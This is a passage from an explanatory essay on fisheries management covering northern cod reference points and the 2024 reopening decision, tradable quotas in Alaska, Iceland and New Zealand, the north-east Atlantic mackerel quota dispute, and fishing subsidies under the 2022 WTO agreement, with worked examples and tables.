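Canada sorts its fish stocks into three zones. A stock below its limit reference point is in the critical zone, where the department considers it seriously harmed. The cautious zone lies between that limit and a higher threshold, and the healthy zone lies above the threshold. From 2010, the limit for northern cod was the average total weight of spawning fish in the 1980s, and the stock was far below it.

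In October 2023 the department adopted a new model, which used data going back to 1954 and took account of capelin. Bernard Vigneault, a senior science official, told MPs that the extra data showed cod could reproduce at a lower stock size than scientists had thought (House of Commons Standing Committee on Fisheries and Oceans, *Evidence, Number 120*, 2024). The lower limit moved the stock into the cautious zone, and the department judged that it had been there since 2016. George Rose, a cod scientist, called this "just a change in the goalposts" in The Independent's *DFO ‘rolling the dice’ with cod fishery announcement, says scientist*.

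The department now sets the limit at 40 per cent of BMSY, the most productive stock size, and the healthy threshold at 80 per cent. Both fall when the sea becomes less productive. In the logistic model BMSY is half of K, the largest stock the waters can support. Suppose K for the example stock falls from 1,000,000 tonnes to 600,000 because there is less food:

| | Productive sea | Less productive sea |
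|---|---|---|
| BMSY (tonnes) | 500,000 | 300,000 |
| Limit, 40% of BMSY (tonnes) | 200,000 | 120,000 |
| Healthy threshold, 80% of BMSY (tonnes) | 400,000 | 240,000 |
| Rating of a stock of 250,000 tonnes | Cautious | Healthy |

Letting the thresholds fall moves the stock from "cautious" to "healthy" without any increase in cod. One reason to let them fall is that if the sea can no longer support as many cod, even a complete ban on fishing may not bring the stock back to its old size. But an official who applies such a rule faithfully may also accept a lasting loss of cod as normal, even if earlier fishing helped to cause it.

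Regular, a department scientist, had warned about this kind of limit in *Extending the Northern Cod (Gadus morhua) Assessment Model* (2025). He found that BMSY changed by about 1 million tonnes depending on which years he used to represent normal conditions. Different assumptions about natural mortality moved the 40 per cent limit by about 260,000 tonnes, but moved an alternative limit, the stock size that produces half the maximum number of young fish, by only 48,000 tonnes. He recommended keeping a limit based on the number of young fish produced.

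### The decision to reopen

In March 2024 the department's scientists thought the stock was more likely to shrink than grow. In their briefing, hosted by FisheryProgress (2024), they estimated a 42 per cent chance that it would fall back into the critical zone by 2027 with no fishing, and a 52 per cent chance if catches doubled. Official guidelines call for more than 75 per cent certainty that a stock will stay above its limit, according to Oceana Canada (2024). The stock would not have met that standard even with no fishing.

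On 26 June the fisheries minister, Diane Lebouthillier, ended the moratorium and set a quota of 18,000 tonnes, up from about 13,000. She appears to have gone against her department's advice. National Fisherman's *Minister ignored DFO advice by opening cod fishery* describes a May briefing note in which the department recommended keeping the moratorium, while political advisers in her office argued that reopening would be "politically a victory". SeafoodSource's *FFAW blames Canadian government for shortened cod season amid reopening dispute* adds that 18,000 tonnes was the highest and riskiest quota officials had offered her.

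But officials had put that option on the list. Adam Burns, an assistant deputy minister, told the MPs that the department offers only options it considers viable. He said the stock was only about 1 per cent less likely to stay in the cautious zone under the chosen quota than under the old catch. He would not confirm that the scientists had opposed the decision.

Making the fishery commercial mattered more than the extra 5,000 tonnes, because it let other members of the Northwest Atlantic Fisheries Organization take 5 per cent of the total catch outside Canada's 200-mile limit. Lebouthillier also let Canadian offshore boats back in, although in 2015 Justin Trudeau had promised the first 115,000 tonnes to inshore and Indigenous fishers. She said she wanted fish plants to have work all year, which small boats could not provide in winter. This helped plant workers and offshore companies but hurt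 inshore fishers.

Sherrylynn Rowe, a cod researcher at Memorial University, called the reopening risky in the same committee's *Evidence, Number 126* (2024). Offshore boats can fish the dense schools that cod form to spawn, and she said scientists did not know enough about where and when this happens to tell whether the seasonal closure would protect those schools.

The quota rose to 38,000 tonnes in 2025. Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *Question Period Note* (2026) justified the rise by saying that the stock had been stable since 2017 and was healthier than scientists had thought. In June 2026 Lebouthillier's successor, Joanne Thompson, raised the quota to 59,000 tonnes.

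### The 2026 assessment

The latest assessment estimates the weight of spawning cod at 542,000 tonnes at the start of 2026, with a 95 per cent range of 423,000 to 696,000. That is 2.3 times the limit, and the model gives a 70 per cent chance that the stock is in the healthy zone.

| Year | Spawners (tonnes) | Natural mortality | Fishing mortality | Reported catch (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 284,000 | 0.39 | 0.03 | 12,475 |
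| 2023 | 291,000 | 0.31 | 0.03 | 13,083 |
| 2024 | 338,000 | 0.22 | 0.03 | 15,705 |
| 2025 | 449,000 | 0.26 | 0.04 | 28,245 |
| 2026 | 542,000 | | | |

If these figures are right, the stock has grown by 60 per cent since 2024, when scientists thought it was more likely to decline. The assessment links the growth to more capelin and to warmer water, which has favoured cod so far. Lebouthillier's risky decision to reopen the fishery seems to have turned out well, but nobody had given her a forecast of this growth when she made it.

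The estimate depends on the scientists' decision to exclude all tagging data from 2020 onwards. Scientists tag cod and use the number of tags that fishers return to estimate what share of the stock boats are catching. Catches have risen since 2020, but tag returns have not, so the tagging data suggested lower fishing mortality than the catches and surveys did. Because of this conflict, the model's past estimates changed every time new data were added. Excluding the tagging data stopped these revisions, but the scientists do not know why fewer tags came back. Fishers may be returning a smaller share of them, or the survey may be missing cod that spend the winter near the coast. The exclusion does not obviously make the stock look healthier, since at face value the tagging data meant that boats were taking an even smaller share of it.

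The assessment also acknowledges that BMSY has fallen in successive assessments, lowering both thresholds. It states that the stock's apparent condition has therefore tended to improve "more than is supported by changes in absolute biomass alone." The department kept such doubts from the public in 1986, but this time it published them, with error ranges, after a review meeting that included the union, university scientists and two conservation groups that criticise its policy.

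### Objections and replies

Both groups dispute the word "healthy". Oceans North's *New DFO definitions don’t mean Northern cod population is healthy* (2025) points out that the new healthy threshold was 270,000 tonnes below the critical limit of a few years earlier. It adds that scientists set the critical limit, but fishery managers, who are open to industry pressure, set the healthy threshold.

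Oceana Canada's *Improved Northern Cod Outlook Doesn’t Mean Recovery* (2026) argues that the better rating does not reflect a meaningful increase in cod. That criticism was fair for the 2023 change but is harder to defend for the past two years. In 2024 scientists estimated that year's spawners at 342,000 tonnes, and the estimate in the new assessment is 338,000, so the later growth does not come from revising the starting point. However, most of that growth comes from the two latest years, which are the hardest to estimate, and the 2025 survey was incomplete. Oceana also notes that capelin are at only about a fifth of their pre-collapse level.

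Supporters of the higher quota reply that boats still take a small share of the fish. Tyler Eddy, a scientist at Memorial University, estimates the share at 5 to 7 per cent a year, compared with a common international standard of about 20 per cent (Forward 2026, *In cod we trust*). The department's estimate of fishing mortality for 2025, 0.04, is lower still. The new quota of 59,000 tonnes will raise these figures, because it is about 11 per cent of the weight of spawners. If the small fisheries outside the quota continue as before and other countries again get their 5 per cent, the total catch will be roughly 65,000 tonnes. For a catch of about this size, the model gives a 44 per cent chance that the stock will be smaller in 2029 than in 2026, but only a 5 per cent chance that it will be in the critical zone.

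The union FFAW-Unifor welcomed the assessment in *Northern Cod Assessment Shows Stock in Healthy Zone* (2026). Steve Ryan, a union representative, said several boats caught cod steadily around Bonavista until early December and landed over 60,000 pounds from one three-day trip. Such reports are weak evidence about the whole stock, since trawlers' catch rates also stayed high before 1992. Carruthers, the union's scientist, pointed out in 2024 that the last acoustic survey of spawning schools was in 2015.

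### The cod of the south coast

The cod off Newfoundland's south coast, which managers call 3Ps, have not recovered. Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *NAFO Subdivision 3Ps Atlantic Cod (Gadus morhua) Stock Assessment in 2025* (2026) estimates 26,700 tonnes of spawners, 40 per cent of the limit reference point, and says this is probably too high. The stock has been in the critical zone since 2000.

This fishery had a moratorium too, from 1993 to 1997, during which the stock grew. After the reopening, fishing mortality jumped to 0.3 by 1999, and the stock began to shrink again. Fishing mortality has been between 0.02 and 0.04 since 2020, about the same as for northern cod, yet the stock has stayed small in a sea that is warming and short of food. Few young fish survive, and cod aged six and over weigh less than half what they did in the mid-1980s.

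The limit for 3Ps cod is a stock size fixed at 66,000 tonnes, based on the level below which scientists have seen only small numbers of young fish. Unlike the limit for northern cod, it does not fall automatically when conditions get worse. The formula in the official rebuilding plan would still have allowed a catch of 1,465 tonnes in 2026. The scientists warned that this was probably too much, because the formula relies on stock estimates that have repeatedly been too high.

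In November 2026 the department said the stock was at some of its lowest levels in history (Fagan, 2026, *New Data on 3Ps Cod Stock Shows Lowest Levels in History*). Thompson now has to set the next quota, and *Minister says it’s Unlikely South Coast Cod TAC Will Go Against the Science* (VOCM, 2026) reports that she is unlikely to go against the scientists' advice.

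## The race to fish and tradable quotas, 1980s to 2026

A total allowable catch limits what the whole fleet may land, without dividing it among the boats. If the regulator closes the season when landings reach the limit, each boat keeps whatever it caught before then, so crews race each other, as the whaling fleets did in the Antarctic. Economists call this the race to fish.

Suppose a regulator lets 200 boats take a combined 100,000 tonnes a year from the example stock. Each boat can land 10 tonnes a day, so the season lasts 50 days and each boat lands 500 tonnes. If one owner buys a bigger engine that raises his boat's catch to 15 tonnes a day, the season ends about three hours earlier and he lands 748 tonnes. If all 200 owners buy one, the season lasts 33 days and each boat still lands 500 tonnes. The fish are no worse off, because the limit still holds, but the owners have paid for 200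 engines without increasing their annual catch.

### Halibut off Alaska

A joint Canadian and American commission limits the catch of Pacific halibut. In the early 1970s the season off Alaska lasted for months. Almost anyone could join the fishery, and the season shrank as more boats joined. By the early 1990s the main fishing areas opened for only two or three days a year, usually 24 hours at a time.

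To earn any income from halibut, an owner had to send his crew out on those days, whatever the weather. Crews worked through the 24 hours without sleep. Some set more hooked line than they could haul back in time, and the lines they abandoned kept killing fish. Processors received most of the year's halibut within a few days and had to freeze it.

In 1995 the US government gave halibut and sablefish fishers individual quotas. The halibut season grew to about eight months, and the number of boats fishing for halibut fell from about 3,400 in 1994 to about 2,000 in 1995. Between those years, Coast Guard search-and-rescue missions in the two fisheries fell by more than half, and the halibut commission estimated that lost gear killed about three quarters fewer fish.

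Rescues are so rare that their number varies a lot by chance, and a smaller fleet needs fewer of them anyway. Pfeiffer and Gratz (2016) give better evidence in *The effect of rights-based fisheries management on risk taking and fishing safety*. They found that sablefish boats' rate of fishing on very windy days off the US west coast fell by 79 per cent after individual quotas began.

The longer season also let boats sell fresh fish. British Columbia had introduced individual halibut quotas in 1991, and Casey, Dewees and colleagues (1995) reported that the share of its catch sold fresh rose from 42 to 94 per cent. The price paid to Alaskan boats rose from just under $2 a pound in 1994 to just over $2 in 1996, though scarcity may explain some of that rise because the catch limit had dropped in 1995. Some of the fishers' gain came from processors, who had built freezing plants for the short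 season and could no longer buy fish so cheaply. Matulich and Clark (2003) estimated that halibut processors lost more than half of their operating profits.

The halibut stock later declined despite individual quotas. Fewer young fish joined the stock and the adults grew more slowly, and the commission cut its limits by more than half between 2004 and 2014. During the earlier race to fish, the commission had kept catches fairly close to its limits, so the fishery was dangerous and wasteful but not badly overfished.

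### What a tradable quota changes

An individual transferable quota (ITQ) is a tradable right to a fixed share of the total allowable catch. In the example, each of the 200 owners might hold 0.5 per cent, which allows 500 tonnes when the limit is 100,000 tonnes. A bigger engine no longer lets an owner catch more fish, so he buys one only if it cuts his costs.

The quota also changes what a loyal skipper should do, even though he is as loyal as before and wants the same thing for the owner. During the race, a skipper who stayed in harbour in a gale lost his owner part of the year's catch. With a quota, he can catch those fish the following week, so sailing into the gale would risk the owner's boat needlessly.

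Trading quota lets boats with lower costs do more of the fishing. Suppose fish sell for $1,000 a tonne, and one owner spends $700 to catch a tonne while a second spends $400. The first owner makes $150,000 by fishing his quota of 500 tonnes. If he instead rents it to the second for $450 a tonne, he makes $225,000 without fishing and the second makes an extra $75,000, but the first owner's crew may lose their jobs.

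A quota share is also worth more when the stock is healthy. If the limit rises from 75,000 to 100,000 tonnes as the stock recovers, a 0.5 per cent share grows from 375 to 500 tonnes. A patient owner, much like Scott's single owner, therefore has a reason to accept a lower limit now.

### Discards and secret landings

Owning a share of the quota gives an owner too little reason to report his whole catch. Suppose 200 owners hold equal shares and one of them lands 100 tonnes in secret. If scientists later cut the limit by 100 tonnes to make up for it, his own quota falls by only half a tonne, and the other 199 owners bear the rest. Between 2002 and 2005, Scottish skippers landed undeclared mackerel and herring worth about £63 million, some of it at factories with hidden scales.

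Quotas can also make it profitable to throw fish away. If large fish sell for $1,500 a tonne and small ones for $800, a tonne of small fish uses up quota that could have brought in $700 more. A crew that can catch another tonne of large fish for $400 makes the owner $300 more by dumping the small ones. The dumped fish die but don't appear in the scientists' catch records.

New Zealand tries to prevent this with a charge called a deemed value. A crew that catches fish without quota may land them but must pay the government for each kilogram. Crews fish beyond their quotas if the charge is too low and dump the extra fish if it is too high. Simmons and colleagues (2016) estimated that New Zealand's real catch from 1950 to 2010 was 2.7 times the reported catch. Their estimate includes decades before the quotas began and relies partly on interviews, and the fisheries ministry disputed it. But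 when the government began putting cameras on boats, crews reported almost 50% more discarded fish, which suggests that many discards had gone unrecorded.

### Seasons, profits and stocks

In *Can Catch Shares Prevent Fisheries Collapse?*, Costello, Gaines and Lynham (2008) compared 121 fisheries with ITQs or similar rights to the rest of a worldwide set of 11,135. They counted a fishery as collapsed if its catch was under a tenth of its historical peak. By 2003, about 27 per cent of the fisheries without such rights had collapsed, roughly twice the share among those with them. They calculated that if every fishery had adopted ITQs from 1970, only 9 per cent would have collapsed.

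Governments did not choose those 121 fisheries at random. Countries with good scientists and honest inspectors, such as Iceland and New Zealand, were the most likely to adopt ITQs, and they might have looked after their fish anyway. Fishers are also more willing to divide up a stock that is still valuable. Costello's team tried to allow for this by comparing fisheries in the same ecosystems and following each fishery before and after the change. The benefit remained, but neither check can rule out that a government tightened its catch limits when it introduced ITQs. Like Salenius, Costello's team judged stocks by their catches, which a strict limit reduces even while the stock recovers.

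Isaksen and Richter (2019) analyzed catch data on some 800 species, using statistical methods meant to separate the effect of property rights from the reasons for adopting them. They too found that ITQs reduced collapses, although the benefit varied between species and countries.

Studies of the fish themselves have found less. Chu (2009) looked at 20 stocks after the switch to ITQs and found that 12 had grown, while the other eight continued to decline. Melnychuk, Essington and colleagues (2012), in *Can catch share fisheries better track management targets?*, compared 345 stocks under three kinds of management:

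| Management | Share of stocks overexploited |
|---|---|
| Limits on fishing effort only | 41% |
| One catch limit for the whole fleet | 13% |
| Catch limit divided into individual or group shares | 9% |

Most of the difference is between fisheries with a catch limit and fisheries without one. Dividing the limit into shares kept catches closer to it from year to year, but the research found no evidence that it increased the weight of fish in the sea. This supports critics who say that the limit, rather than the shares, conserves fish. However, the comparison is not a clean test, because a stock's region mattered more than how it was managed.

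The evidence on the race itself is much stronger. *Catch shares slow the race to fish* (Birkenbach, Kaczan and Smith, 2017) matches each of 39 US fisheries that adopted individual or group shares with a similar fishery that had not, and compares how landings were spread over the year before and after the change. Seasons became longer in the fisheries with shares, relative to their matches. The matching accounts for causes that affected both fisheries in a pair, such as a change in fuel prices, but not for all those that affected only one.

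Profits seem to have risen too. Newell, Sanchirico and Kerr (2005) analysed 15 years of quota trading for 33 species in New Zealand. Quota prices rose, particularly for stocks whose catch limits the government had cut sharply at the start. Buyers would probably not have paid more unless they expected to earn more.

### Iceland and New Zealand

Iceland gave its cod boats individual quotas in 1984 and made them fully tradable from 1991. The cod did not recover at once. Ministers often set limits above the scientific advice, and small boats fished partly outside the system. In 1995 the government adopted a rule that limited the catch to a quarter of the fishable stock, but scientists then overestimated the stock. In 2007 the government cut the cod limit from 193,000 tonnes to 130,000, and later lowered the rule's share to a fifth. Within a decade the spawning stock was the largest in about forty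 years.

Iceland cut its cod quota by about a third in 2007, compared with the eighth that Canada's minister took off the northern cod quota for 1989. Icelandic quota owners held shares that would gain value if the cod recovered, which may have made the loss easier to accept. But ministers had gone against their scientists' advice for years while owners held the same shares.

New Zealand introduced individual transferable quotas (ITQs) for its main fisheries in 1986. At first each quota was a fixed number of tonnes, so the government had to buy quota back whenever it wanted to reduce the catch. It had expected to sell more quota as stocks grew, but the catch limits for orange roughy needed large, expensive cuts. In 1990 the government changed each quota to a percentage of the total catch limit, and quota owners have since borne the cost of cuts.

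Quota owners sometimes asked for cuts themselves. Around 2000, owners in the southern rock lobster fishery supported two reductions, and the stock recovered enough that the catch limit later rose above its old level. But by 2000 the orange roughy stock on the Challenger Plateau, west of New Zealand, was down to about 3 per cent of its unfished size, and the government closed that fishery for a decade. Orange roughy can live for more than a century and do not breed until they are about 30, and scientists had overestimated how fast they reproduce. By Clark's reasoning, owners would have had little financial incentive to spare such a slow-growing fish even if they had known the true numbers.

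Both countries gave the first quotas free to people who were already fishing, and over time fewer owners held them. In Iceland, companies that each held more than 1 per cent of the cod quota together owned about a quarter of it in 1984 and about half in 1994. Some owners rented quota to other boats, whose crews had to pay part of the rent from their share of the catch. Fishermen went on strike over this several times in the 1990s. In 2007 the UN Human Rights Committee found that Iceland had discriminated against two fishermen by giving the original quota holders a permanent privilege.

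Iceland reopened some fishing to small boats in 2009, under a catch limit they share each summer. This brought back the race to fish, and in several recent years the boats have used up the limit in July.

The New Zealand government removed most part-time fishers from the industry a few years before it handed out quotas. Many were Māori, and an 1840 treaty had guaranteed Māori fishing rights. After a court challenge, a 1992 settlement gave Māori half of Sealord, a large fishing company, and 20 per cent of the quota for any species added later. In Alaska, Carothers, Lew and Sepez (2010) found that people in small, remote villages were more likely to sell their halibut quota than to buy more. Alaska's rules capped how much quota one person could own and let villages buy it together, but few villages could afford much.

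### Mackerel and its six coastal states

North-east Atlantic mackerel swim through the waters of Norway, the UK, the Faroe Islands, Iceland, Greenland and the European Union, and Russian boats catch them in international waters. Most of the boats have individual quotas from their own countries, so their skippers have little reason to race each other. But no authority divides the total catch among the countries. The International Council for the Exploration of the Sea (ICES) advises all these governments, and since 2010 catches have exceeded its advice by 39 per cent on average, according to its *Mackerel (Scomber scombrus) in subareas 1-8 and 14 and in divisions 9.a* (2025).

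Part of the quarrel began when mackerel spread north and west. Iceland's catch rose from 363 tonnes in 2005 to 112,286 in 2008. Countries base their claims to a share partly on past catches, so a government that limits its catch may weaken its claim. A company with 5 per cent of its country's quota also gains 500 tonnes whenever the government claims another 10,000, while boats from every country share the damage to the stock.

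The Scottish Government's *Management of shared fish stocks* records that all six coastal states accepted the advised limit of 576,958 tonnes for 2025. They did not agree how to divide it, and the quotas governments declared added up to 760,714 tonnes, 32 per cent above the limit.

In September 2025 ICES estimated the spawning stock at 2.74 million tonnes, below its limit reference point of 3.07 million, and cut its advice for 2026 by 70 per cent. Its usual rule lowers the target fishing rate in proportion when the stock is below 4.12 million tonnes:

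F = 0.191 × 2.74/4.12 = 0.127

That rate would allow a catch of 299,010 tonnes. But when a stock is below the limit, ICES also seeks a catch that gives it at least an even chance of being above the limit after the fishing year. The forecast gave a 57 per cent chance that the stock would still be below the limit in 2027 if 299,010 tonnes were caught, and a 39 per cent chance even with no fishing. ICES therefore advised a catch of 174,357 tonnes.

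The lower figure depended on an assumption about how many young fish would join the stock. The Pelagic Advisory Council (PelAC), which represents the fishing industry and other groups before the EU, pointed out that an ICES working group had supported a forecast based on the years from 2014. The group that drafted the advice used the less productive years from 2017 instead. PelAC (2026) attributes the fall from 299,010 to 174,357 tonnes to this change.

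On 15 December 2025 Norway, the UK, the Faroes and Iceland chose the higher figure. The UK Government's *Agreed Record of Fisheries Consultations between the Faroe Islands, Iceland, Norway* (2025) sets out their shares, which add up to 79.45 per cent and apply until the end of 2028. The EU was not part of the deal, and Europêche, which represents its fishing industry, complained in *Four-party mackerel agreement sidelines EU, rewards overfishing and creates unlevel playing field* (2025) that the EU was following the scientific advice while its competitors were not.

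The EU then based its own quotas on the same 299,010 tonnes. In a letter to the advisory council, the European Commission (2026) said it had done so "to avoid placing EU fishers at a disadvantage". It also objected that Norway and the UK had given themselves much larger shares than in 2020 and expected the EU to accept a smaller one. The six coastal states' quotas added up to about 108 per cent of the total.

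Russia added 67,548 tonnes (The Brussels Times, *EU-led restrictions slash Russian mackerel catch limits in tough new crackdown*, 2026), bringing the declared quotas to about 390,000 tonnes, more than twice the advised catch. The EU's decision closely followed the logic of the two-country fishing game. Its officials served their fishers faithfully, and, as in the whaling talks, a tougher negotiator would mainly have won a larger share.

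| Year | Scientific advice (tonnes) | Declared quotas (tonnes) | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 576,958 | 760,714 | Six states accept the advised total but not shares |
| 2026 | 174,357 | About 390,000 | Four states agree on 299,010 tonnes and their own shares |
| 2027 | 352,938 | | The four states' shares still apply |

The mackerel stock did better than ICES had forecast. Norway's Institute of Marine Research estimates it at 3.2 million tonnes in 2026, just above the limit (Havforskningsinstituttet, 2026, *Kvoteråd for pelagiske arter 2027*). The institute credits a good number of two-year-old fish and the cut in catches, which halved from the year before to about 400,000 tonnes. Ian Gatt, who chairs a group of Scottish mackerel catchers and processors, said the improvement "vindicates" the 2026 decision (Strong, 2026, *Industry welcomes mackerel stock increase*).

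The improvement is weak evidence for that. ICES forecast that the stock at spawning time in 2026 would be 2.78 million tonnes with no fishing that year and 2.68 million with a catch of about 604,000 tonnes. The choice of limit therefore could not have changed the 2026 figure much, and most of the surprise must have come from the young fish or from a better estimate of the stock. The extra catch will affect the stock mainly in later years.

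The advised mackerel catch for 2027 is twice that advised for 2026, but NewsIreland.EU's *Scientists advise cutting mackerel catch* (2026) notes that it still means catching 11 per cent less. Even if everyone follows the advice, the Norwegian institute gives a 33 per cent chance that the stock will be below the limit in 2028. According to Sedova's *Российская делегация участвует в сессии международной комиссии по рыболовству в Северо-восточной Атлантике* (2026), the head of Russia's delegation to the regional fisheries commission said in November that the commission's members still had no agreement on sharing quotas for mackerel and similar fish.

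Since August the commission has capped Russia's catch in international waters at 1,495 tonnes and barred other members' vessels from refuelling boats that exceed the cap. If these measures fail, and the coastal states claim the same percentages as in 2026 and Russia the same tonnage, a total limit of 352,938 tonnes would lead to quotas of about 449,000 tonnes, 27 per cent above that limit.

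## Fishing subsidies, overcapacity and the WTO agreement, 1990s to 2026

Governments that argue over their shares of a fish stock often also subsidise their own boats to fish it. In the early 1990s FAO calculated that the world's fishing fleets had spent about $124 billion in 1989 to land fish worth about $70 billion, and inferred that subsidies filled much of the gap. In a 1998 study for the World Bank, Matteo Milazzo, an American fisheries official, added up the subsidy programmes he could find. They came to $14 to 20 billion a year, far below FAO's gap but still around a fifth of the value of the catch.

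Fishing subsidies can create overcapacity, in which a fleet has more catching power than it needs to take a sustainable catch.

### Cheaper boats and fewer fish

Under open access, boats keep arriving until the stock falls to c/(pq), where c is what a boat costs its owner each year. Suppose the government pays $100,000 of the $400,000 annual cost of a boat in the example fishery, through cheap fuel, a construction grant or income support for the crew. The table shows the result.

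| | No subsidy | Subsidy of $100,000 a boat |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly cost to the owner | $400,000 | $300,000 |
| Stock once settled (tonnes) | 400,000 | 300,000 |
| Boats | 240 | 280 |
| Yearly catch (tonnes) | 96,000 | 84,000 |
| Yearly cost to taxpayers | 0 | $28 million |

The subsidy costs taxpayers $28 million a year and reduces the catch by 12,000 tonnes. Like better equipment, a subsidy raises the long-term catch only if the stock is still well above BMSY, the biomass that produces the maximum sustainable yield.

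When a catch limit is enforced, extra boats shorten the season instead of increasing the catch, but their owners have a reason to press for a higher limit.

### How much governments spend

Researchers sort subsidies by what the money buys. Capacity-enhancing subsidies, such as fuel support and grants for new boats, make fishing cheaper. Beneficial subsidies pay for management, conservation or research. A third group, which includes aid to fishers, is ambiguous because its effect depends on how a government runs it. Dialogue Earth's *Majority of global fishing subsidies harmful, report finds* gives the example of a project in Bangladesh that supports fishers through hard times. If run carelessly, such a scheme could attract more people to the same waters.

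The most widely used estimate of global fisheries subsidies comes from a team led by Rashid Sumaila, an economist at the University of British Columbia. *Updated estimates and analysis of global fisheries subsidies* (Mallory, Sumaila and colleagues, 2019) put the world total for 2018 at $35.4 billion and classed $22.2 billion of it, or 63 per cent, as capacity-enhancing. About $7 billion of the capacity-enhancing subsidies went on fuel, according to *The WTO's 'Agreement on Fisheries Subsidies' will mark its first anniversary* (Gresser, 2026), and large boats received about $28 billion of the overall total.

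The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, later found a much lower figure of $10.7 billion a year in 2020–22 across 41 countries and territories, according to IISD's *Government Support to Fisheries*. Those places account for about 70 per cent of world fishing, so scaling up in proportion gives a world total of only about $15 billion. Most of the difference must therefore come from what each team counts and how it treats missing data. Sumaila's group fills gaps with estimates, and in its latest update, described in *Revisiting Global Fisheries Subsidies* (Schuhbauer, Bari and colleagues, 2026), it replaces a missing figure with the median for countries of similar wealth and region, scaled to the size of the fishery.

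Neither total measures harm to fish, because the same fuel subsidy does more damage in an open fishery than in one with an enforced limit. The OECD allows for this in its finding that 65 per cent of support risks encouraging overfishing or illegal fishing where management is not effective, according to WeAreAquaculture's *Governments must tackle overfishing with smarter subsidies, OECD warns*.

### Fishing at a loss on the high seas

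The clearest evidence that subsidies keep boats fishing comes from the high seas, the waters beyond national jurisdiction. In *The economics of fishing the high seas* (2018), Sala, Mayorga and colleagues used satellite tracks to estimate what boats spent there. In 2014 high-seas fleets sold about $7.6 billion worth of fish, spent between $6.2 billion and $8 billion, and received $4.2 billion in subsidies. Without subsidies, as much as 54 per cent of high-seas fishing grounds would have been unprofitable at that year's level of fishing. Low pay for crews also kept some fleets going.

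The amount of support for fishing on the high seas is uncertain. Research backed by the conservation group Oceana traced only $800 million of the ten largest providers' harmful subsidies to fishing on the high seas, and another $5.4 billion to fishing in the waters of 116 other nations (Jotup's *New Oceana-Supported Research Maps Wealthy Nations' Harmful Fisheries Subsidies*). It covered fewer countries and fewer kinds of subsidy than Sala's team did. But if support on the high seas is closer to the lower figure, cheap labour and unreported catches may explain more of the apparently unprofitable fishing there.

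Mongabay's *The hidden cost of fisheries subsidies* (2026) compares subsidies for fishing in other nations' waters to a transfer of depletion risk, because a coastal state that cannot monitor its waters well bears the loss of fish.

### Why a government keeps paying

In a country with ten million taxpayers, the subsidy in the example would cost each of them $2.80 a year. If the subsidy ended, each of the 280 boats would lose $100,000 in the first year, and about 40 would eventually leave the fishery. Crews and boatyard workers would remember this at the next election, while few taxpayers would notice the saving. A minister who keeps paying the subsidy is serving the voters who care most about it, although the large share of subsidies going to big boats suggests that companies often benefit more than the average fisher.

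Ending subsidies alone is even harder when countries share a stock. Suppose two countries each subsidise 140 of the 280 boats, and one of them stops. The other country's boats still break even at a stock of 300,000 tonnes. At that size an unsubsidised boat lands fish worth $300,000 and costs $400,000 to run, so the first country's whole fleet goes out of business. The second country's fleet grows to 280 boats, and the stock does not recover. The first country's taxpayers save $14 million a year, but its minister has to explain to fishing communities why foreigners now catch all the fish. If the countries stop together, each keeps 120 boats and the stock returns to 400,000 tonnes.

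### Plants and winter benefits in Newfoundland

From 1957, Canada let self-employed fishers claim unemployment insurance. By the 1980s, many Newfoundland fishers caught cod in summer and lived on benefits in winter. Where unemployment was high, fish plant workers could qualify with as little as ten weeks' work and then draw benefits for most of the rest of the year.

These payments can act like a fuel subsidy. Suppose $200,000 of the $400,000 cost of a boat in the example is the income its crew need to stay in fishing. If winter benefits provide half of that income, the boat has to pay the crew only $100,000, so c falls to $300,000.

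Governments also helped fishers buy boats and kept companies in business. The number of registered fishers in Newfoundland roughly doubled in the second half of the 1970s because people expected the 200-mile limit to bring more cod. When the big trawler companies ran out of money in the early 1980s, Ottawa paid to reorganise them and for a few years owned most of the largest one, Fishery Products International. Newfoundland's government licensed the plants, while the national insurance scheme paid the laid-off workers. A provincial minister who approved another plant therefore brought a town weeks of work and months of benefits, and the rest of Canada paid much of the cost.

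The benefits do not explain the cod collapse by themselves, because quotas limited the offshore catch and inshore fishers often landed less than their allowance. The benefits probably did more harm by keeping more people and plants dependent on cod than the fish could support, which made every proposed quota cut harder to accept. They also kept families out of poverty in villages with few other jobs. After the closure, Ottawa set up a $1.9 billion aid programme to support people and help them leave fishing, but most of the money went on income support.

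### What the 2022 agreement bans

An agreement in which many countries cut subsidies together can remove the penalty for stopping alone. The World Trade Organization (WTO), whose 166 members negotiate trade rules, began talks on fishing subsidies in 2001 and adopted an agreement in June 2022. Its text, printed in the British Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Protocol amending the Marrakesh Agreement Establishing the World Trade Organization* (2023), forbids governments to subsidise:

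- a vessel or operator that has engaged in illegal, unreported or unregulated fishing;
- fishing for an overfished stock;
- fishing on parts of the high seas that no regional fisheries organisation manages.

The ban on subsidising illegal fishing applies once a boat has a formal finding against it from the country whose waters it fished in, the country whose flag it flies or a regional organisation. The ban lasts at least as long as the resulting penalty or blacklisting. But no government has to investigate a boat.

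Under the WTO agreement, a stock counts as overfished if the coastal state or the regional organisation in charge recognises it as overfished. Even then, subsidies may continue if they, or other measures, aim to rebuild the stock. Under these rules, Canada would probably have been free to subsidise cod fishing in 1988, because its officials believed the stock was growing.

Until September 2027, other members cannot act against a developing country's subsidies for illegal fishing or for fishing overfished stocks in its own waters. Temporary disaster relief that only restores a fleet to its earlier size is exempt from the high-seas ban, but not from the bans on subsidies for illegal fishing or for fishing overfished stocks. The agreement does not cover fish farming, inland fishing or the fees one government pays another for access to its waters.

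Members must report their subsidies and, as far as possible, the condition of the stocks and the names of the boats that benefit. A member that thinks another has broken a ban can bring a case under the WTO's disputes system, which can end in trade sanctions. However, the WTO's appeals body stopped working in December 2019 for lack of judges, so a losing government can stall a ruling by appealing.

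### Who has joined

The agreement took effect on 15 September 2025, when Brazil, Kenya, Vietnam and Tonga pushed ratifications past two thirds of the membership (IISD's *WTO Fisheries Subsidies Agreement Enters into Force*). India became the 123rd member to ratify on 20 July 2026, according to Outlook Business' *India joins WTO fisheries subsidies pact, becomes 123rd member to ratify* (2026). The table uses Gresser's breakdown of the 2018 estimate.

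| Subsidiser | Subsidies of all kinds, 2018 | Ratified? |
|---|---|---|
| China | $7.5 billion | Yes |
| European Union | $3.8 billion | Yes |
| United States | $3.4 billion | Yes |
| South Korea | $3.2 billion | Yes |
| Japan | $2.9 billion | Yes |
| Russia | $1.5 billion | Yes |
| Thailand | $1.1 billion | Not by April 2026 |
| Indonesia | $0.9 billion | No |

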